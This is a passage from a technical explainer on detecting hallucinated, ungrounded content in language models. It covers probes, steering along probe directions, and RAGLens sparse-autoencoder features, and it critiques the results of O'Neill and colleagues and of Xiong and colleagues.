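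The comparison is also uneven because the probe learned from 15,090 labeled answers, while the prompted model had no examples. MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents, scored 0.663 on the same answers, about the same as the prompted 3B model. Part of the probe's lead could therefore come from learning RAGTruth's conventions.

Those conventions can't be the main obstacle to a good verdict, however, since GPT-5.4-mini nearly matched Parchiev and colleagues' best probes with a prompt alone, and their fine-tuned Qwen3-4B judge beat them all. A small model can therefore learn to express the distinction in its output, but fine-tuning may also improve how well it represents the distinction internally. A more direct test of whether a model encodes more than its output expresses would leave the model unchanged and use the same few hundred labels to choose a prompt and to train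 a probe.

### Steering along a probe's direction

A gap between hidden states and verdicts suggests that a model doesn't fully use what its states contain. Researchers test whether it uses a particular direction by steering. At a chosen layer, they add a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the hidden state while the model writes:

$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\dfrac{\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$

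A positive $\alpha$ moves the state toward what the probe labels ungrounded, and a negative one moves it away. The probe's score before the sigmoid always rises by $\alpha\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$, because

$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}' + b = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b + \alpha\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$

The change in score is therefore guaranteed, and only the change in the text is informative.

O'Neill and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B as it summarized news articles. They trained a probe on the model's layer 10, added the probe's direction to that layer once at the start of generation, and let the model write 50 tokens. They repeated this for values of $\alpha$ from −60 to 60, with 128 summaries at each value. GPT-4.1 judged whether each summary contained unsupported content, and a text-matching program measured repetition.

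| Steering strength | Summaries with ungrounded content | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| +60 | 0.86 | Below 0.05 |

The difference in ungrounded content is far too large to be sampling error. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the direction has a causal effect and could help reduce hallucinations.

Repetition makes the second claim doubtful. A summary that repeats itself has less room for invented details. Suppose the repetition rate is the share of summaries that repeat, and 25% of those contain ungrounded content. If the remaining summaries were ungrounded as often as at +60, the overall rate at −60 would be

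$0.84 \times 0.25 + 0.16 \times 0.86 = 0.35$

That is exactly the reported rate, with no improvement in the summaries that don't repeat. Scoring those summaries separately would show whether steering makes normal text more faithful.

The side effect is another reason to suspect that the probe partly measures repetition. The Gemma-2-9B probe gave its lowest scores to repetitive text, and pushing the 2B model toward low scores made it write repetitively.

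O'Neill and colleagues describe no control with a random direction of the same length. A large enough push in any of many directions could disturb a model so much that it loses track of the article. But reversing a random push would probably not reverse its effect, so the two-sided pattern is some evidence that this direction is special, though it is hard to judge how special without the control.

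O'Neill and colleagues' attribution analysis used a probe at layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, a different model from the one they steered. The feed-forward sublayer in layer 8 raised the probe's score most, layer 7 raised it less, and layer 9 lowered it strongly. The other feed-forward sublayers contributed less than 0.02, and no attention head had a consistent effect. The pattern was the same on all three datasets. The layers they call "late" are therefore layers 7 to 9, in the first quarter of a 42-layer model.

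Averaging only over high-scoring examples may not show which layers help the probe separate grounded from ungrounded sentences. If layer 8 added 5 to every sentence's score, it would dominate the average without helping to separate the two groups, and the probe's constant $b$ would cancel it. This fixed contribution would also look the same on every dataset. Subtracting the average for supported sentences would remove it.

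### RAGLens and its features

The repetition result suggests that a probe's direction can mix several properties, which sparse autoencoders are meant to separate. The autoencoder that Xiong and colleagues used for Llama-2-7B converts each hidden state into 131,072 features, of which at most 192 are active at any token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable thing, such as a date or a place name. The autoencoder learns its features from general text, without groundedness labels.

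RAGLens selects and combines the useful features in three steps:

1. It takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the answer, $\bar{z}_k$.
2. It ranks features by their mutual information with the label $\ell$, and keeps the top 1,000.
3. It fits a generalized additive model, which learns a separate curve $f_k$ for each feature and adds up the results.

Mutual information is

$I(\bar{z}_k;\ell) = H(\ell) - H(\ell \mid \bar{z}_k)$

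where $H(\ell)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(\ell \mid \bar{z}_k)$ is what remains once the feature's value is known. Suppose half the answers are ungrounded, and a feature is active in 40% of them and in 10% of the grounded ones. Knowing whether it is active reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.91, so the feature provides 0.09 bits. No single feature of this strength would make a good detector, but many together can.

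The additive model computes

$\log\dfrac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_k f_k(\bar{z}_k)$

where $p$ is the probability that the answer is ungrounded. Because the features only add up, a researcher can see how much each one contributed to a decision. The curves also help accuracy. With Llama-2-7B on the three RAGTruth tasks, replacing them with straight lines lowered AUROC by 0.036 to 0.053.

A drawback of taking the highest value is that longer answers give a feature more chances to be active. A feature that is active at a random 1% of tokens will appear in 39% of 50-token answers and 63% of 100-token answers. If ungrounded answers are longer, as in RAGTruth's question-answering task, a meaningless feature can have high mutual information with the label. Xiong and colleagues justify taking the highest value with a theorem, but it assumes all answers have the same length.

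GPT-5 described each feature from 24 examples of where it is active. In Llama-3.1-8B, feature 22790 responds to unsupported numbers and times, such as an age that the article never gives. Feature 17721 responds to words copied from the source and lowers the predicted risk. Some features look more like topic detectors. One in Llama-2-13B is most active at claims about outdoor seating, and it would be useful on restaurant overviews even if its activity didn't depend on the restaurant's record.

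These descriptions are approximate. The prompt described the feature to GPT-5 as related to hallucination, which may have influenced its answers. When GPT-5 used its description of feature 22790 to predict the feature's activity in 24 new examples, the correlation was 0.67, so the description accounts for a little under half of the variance in activity.

Feature 22790 can be active before the error, for example at "of" in "at the age of". Llama-3.1-8B was processing a RAGTruth answer written by another model, and it could detect from the text so far that an age was coming and that the article contained none. A signal before the onset token therefore doesn't require access to the internal state of the model that wrote the answer.

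### Editing the documents under a feature

Xiong and colleagues also edited the source while keeping the answer unchanged, a test that most probe studies lack. They chose one example from each RAGTruth task and measured feature 37877 in Llama-3.1-8B, a feature GPT-5 had described as responding to unsupported precise numbers.

In the summarization example, an article says that eligibility for a military medal has been renewed "retroactive to January 1", and the answer adds the year 2021. When the researchers changed the article to "January 1, 2023", the feature stayed active at the answer's date. When they changed it to "January 1, 2021", its activity dropped sharply. The answer is identical in both versions, so its wording can't explain the difference.

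In the question-answering example, which is about making candy, one passage gives 235 to 240 degrees Fahrenheit for the soft-ball stage, and another gives 245 to 250 for the firm-ball stage. The answer gives the firm-ball range for the soft-ball stage. Changing the second passage to give that range for the soft-ball stage reduced the feature's activity, as did removing all the passages. Xiong and colleagues infer that the feature detects conflict with a source rather than false numbers in general.

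However, the edit apparently left the first passage unchanged, so the documents now gave two different temperatures for the same stage. The feature's activity still fell, so it may respond to whether some passage closely matches the phrase, which is simpler than judging what the documents as a whole support. Such matching could also explain the medal example, because the edit put the answer's exact date into the article.

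This is still some of the most direct evidence that part of the signal depends on the documents. But it covers only one feature and three examples, which the researchers picked because the feature was already highly active. Repeating the edits on a few hundred randomly chosen errors, and measuring the whole detector's score, would show how typical those three examples are.

### Altering a feature while the model writes

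In a further set of examples, Xiong and colleagues set a feature to a fixed value just before the point where an error could occur, and let the model continue. If the autoencoder represents feature $k$ by the direction $\mathbf{d}_k$, changing its value from $z_k$ to $v$ amounts to

$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (v - z_k)\,\mathbf{d}_k$

The first two rows use feature 22790, and the last uses feature 71784 in Llama-2-13B, which responds to claims about opening hours and ratings.

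| What the model was writing | Feature at −20 | Feature at 0 | Feature at +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An age that the source doesn't give | "30" | "25" | "an unspecified age" |
| A release date that the source doesn't give | "2016" | "the future" | "an unspecified time frame" |
| Opening hours, with Monday listed as 0:0–0:0 | 11:00 to 21:00 every day | 11:00 to 21:00 every day | "Monday: 0:00 - 0:00" |

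Raising these features made the text more faithful, although high values predict ungrounded content. In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, pushing toward "ungrounded" produced more ungrounded text. Both results can be right, because a feature that predicts errors could either help cause them or act as a signal that the rest of the model sometimes uses to avoid them. Raising the first kind of feature would produce more errors, and raising the second would produce fewer. Both kinds would be active around errors, so a probe trained on labels can't distinguish them.

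Xiong and colleagues favor the warning interpretation for feature 22790. Their examples fit it, but they chose only a few, to illustrate the effect. "An unspecified age" is also an odd phrase for a summary, which suggests that the feature at +20 pushes the model toward words about missing information. That could improve these sentences but damage others where the source gives an age. Testing the feature on those other sentences would show whether it discourages only guesses or all numbers.

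Feature 71784 usually becomes active only when the model is already writing the wrong time, so a correction that waited for it would come too late to prevent the error. Xiong and colleagues therefore reduced errors mainly by telling the model about them afterwards. They gave Llama-2-7B its own answer, stated that it contained hallucinations, and asked for a revision. In a second version, they also listed the spans that RAGLens had flagged.

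| Judge | Original answers | After a general warning | After a warning with spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| o3 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| People, 45 answers | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

The percentages are shares of answers with ungrounded content. The automatic judges give different error rates, but all show a small improvement, and listing the spans helps more than the warning alone. The larger drop among human judges is a difference of seven answers, from 32 to 25. Llama-2-7B apparently can correct some of its mistakes once a prompt points them out, so having the information in its hidden states was not enough to prevent them. A control that lists random spans is needed to show that the improvement comes from RAGLens and not from a second attempt at a shorter list of claims.

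### What an intervention can prove

A successful intervention proves that changing the hidden state in that way changes the text, but not that the probe's label correctly describes what changed. This is partly because of how probes learn. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, where the first is a groundedness signal plus the topic, and the second is the topic alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), because this removes the topic. Steering along (1, −1) raises the first number and lowers the second, so it also changes the topic, even though the topic is unrelated to the label. An accurate probe can therefore give a misleading direction for steering.

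A large change may also produce effects that wouldn't occur at ordinary values. In ordinary use, the autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B never gives a feature a value below zero, so −20 puts the model in a state that its own processing wouldn't produce. The same concern applies to $\alpha = \pm 60$ if natural states vary much less than that along the probe's direction.

A failed intervention is just as hard to interpret. The model might not use the direction, in which case the probe detects a by-product. But the model might also hold the same information at other tokens or recompute it in later layers, which would undo a change made in one place. The researcher could also have chosen the wrong layer, or intervened after earlier layers had already determined the next word. The probe would detect ungrounded spans equally well in all of these cases.

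Using values that the model produces itself would be more informative. In the hurricane example, a researcher could run the model up to "six to" twice, once with the original article and once with an article edited to forecast 11, then copy only the component along the probe's direction from one run to the other. If the model uses this direction to keep to its source, the copy should shift probability between "nine" and "11", and copying the component along a random direction should not. If probability instead moves to repeated phrases or vague wording, the direction represents something else. A probe trained on an observer can only be tested this way on the observer's own writing, which doesn't show what the original generator did with the article.
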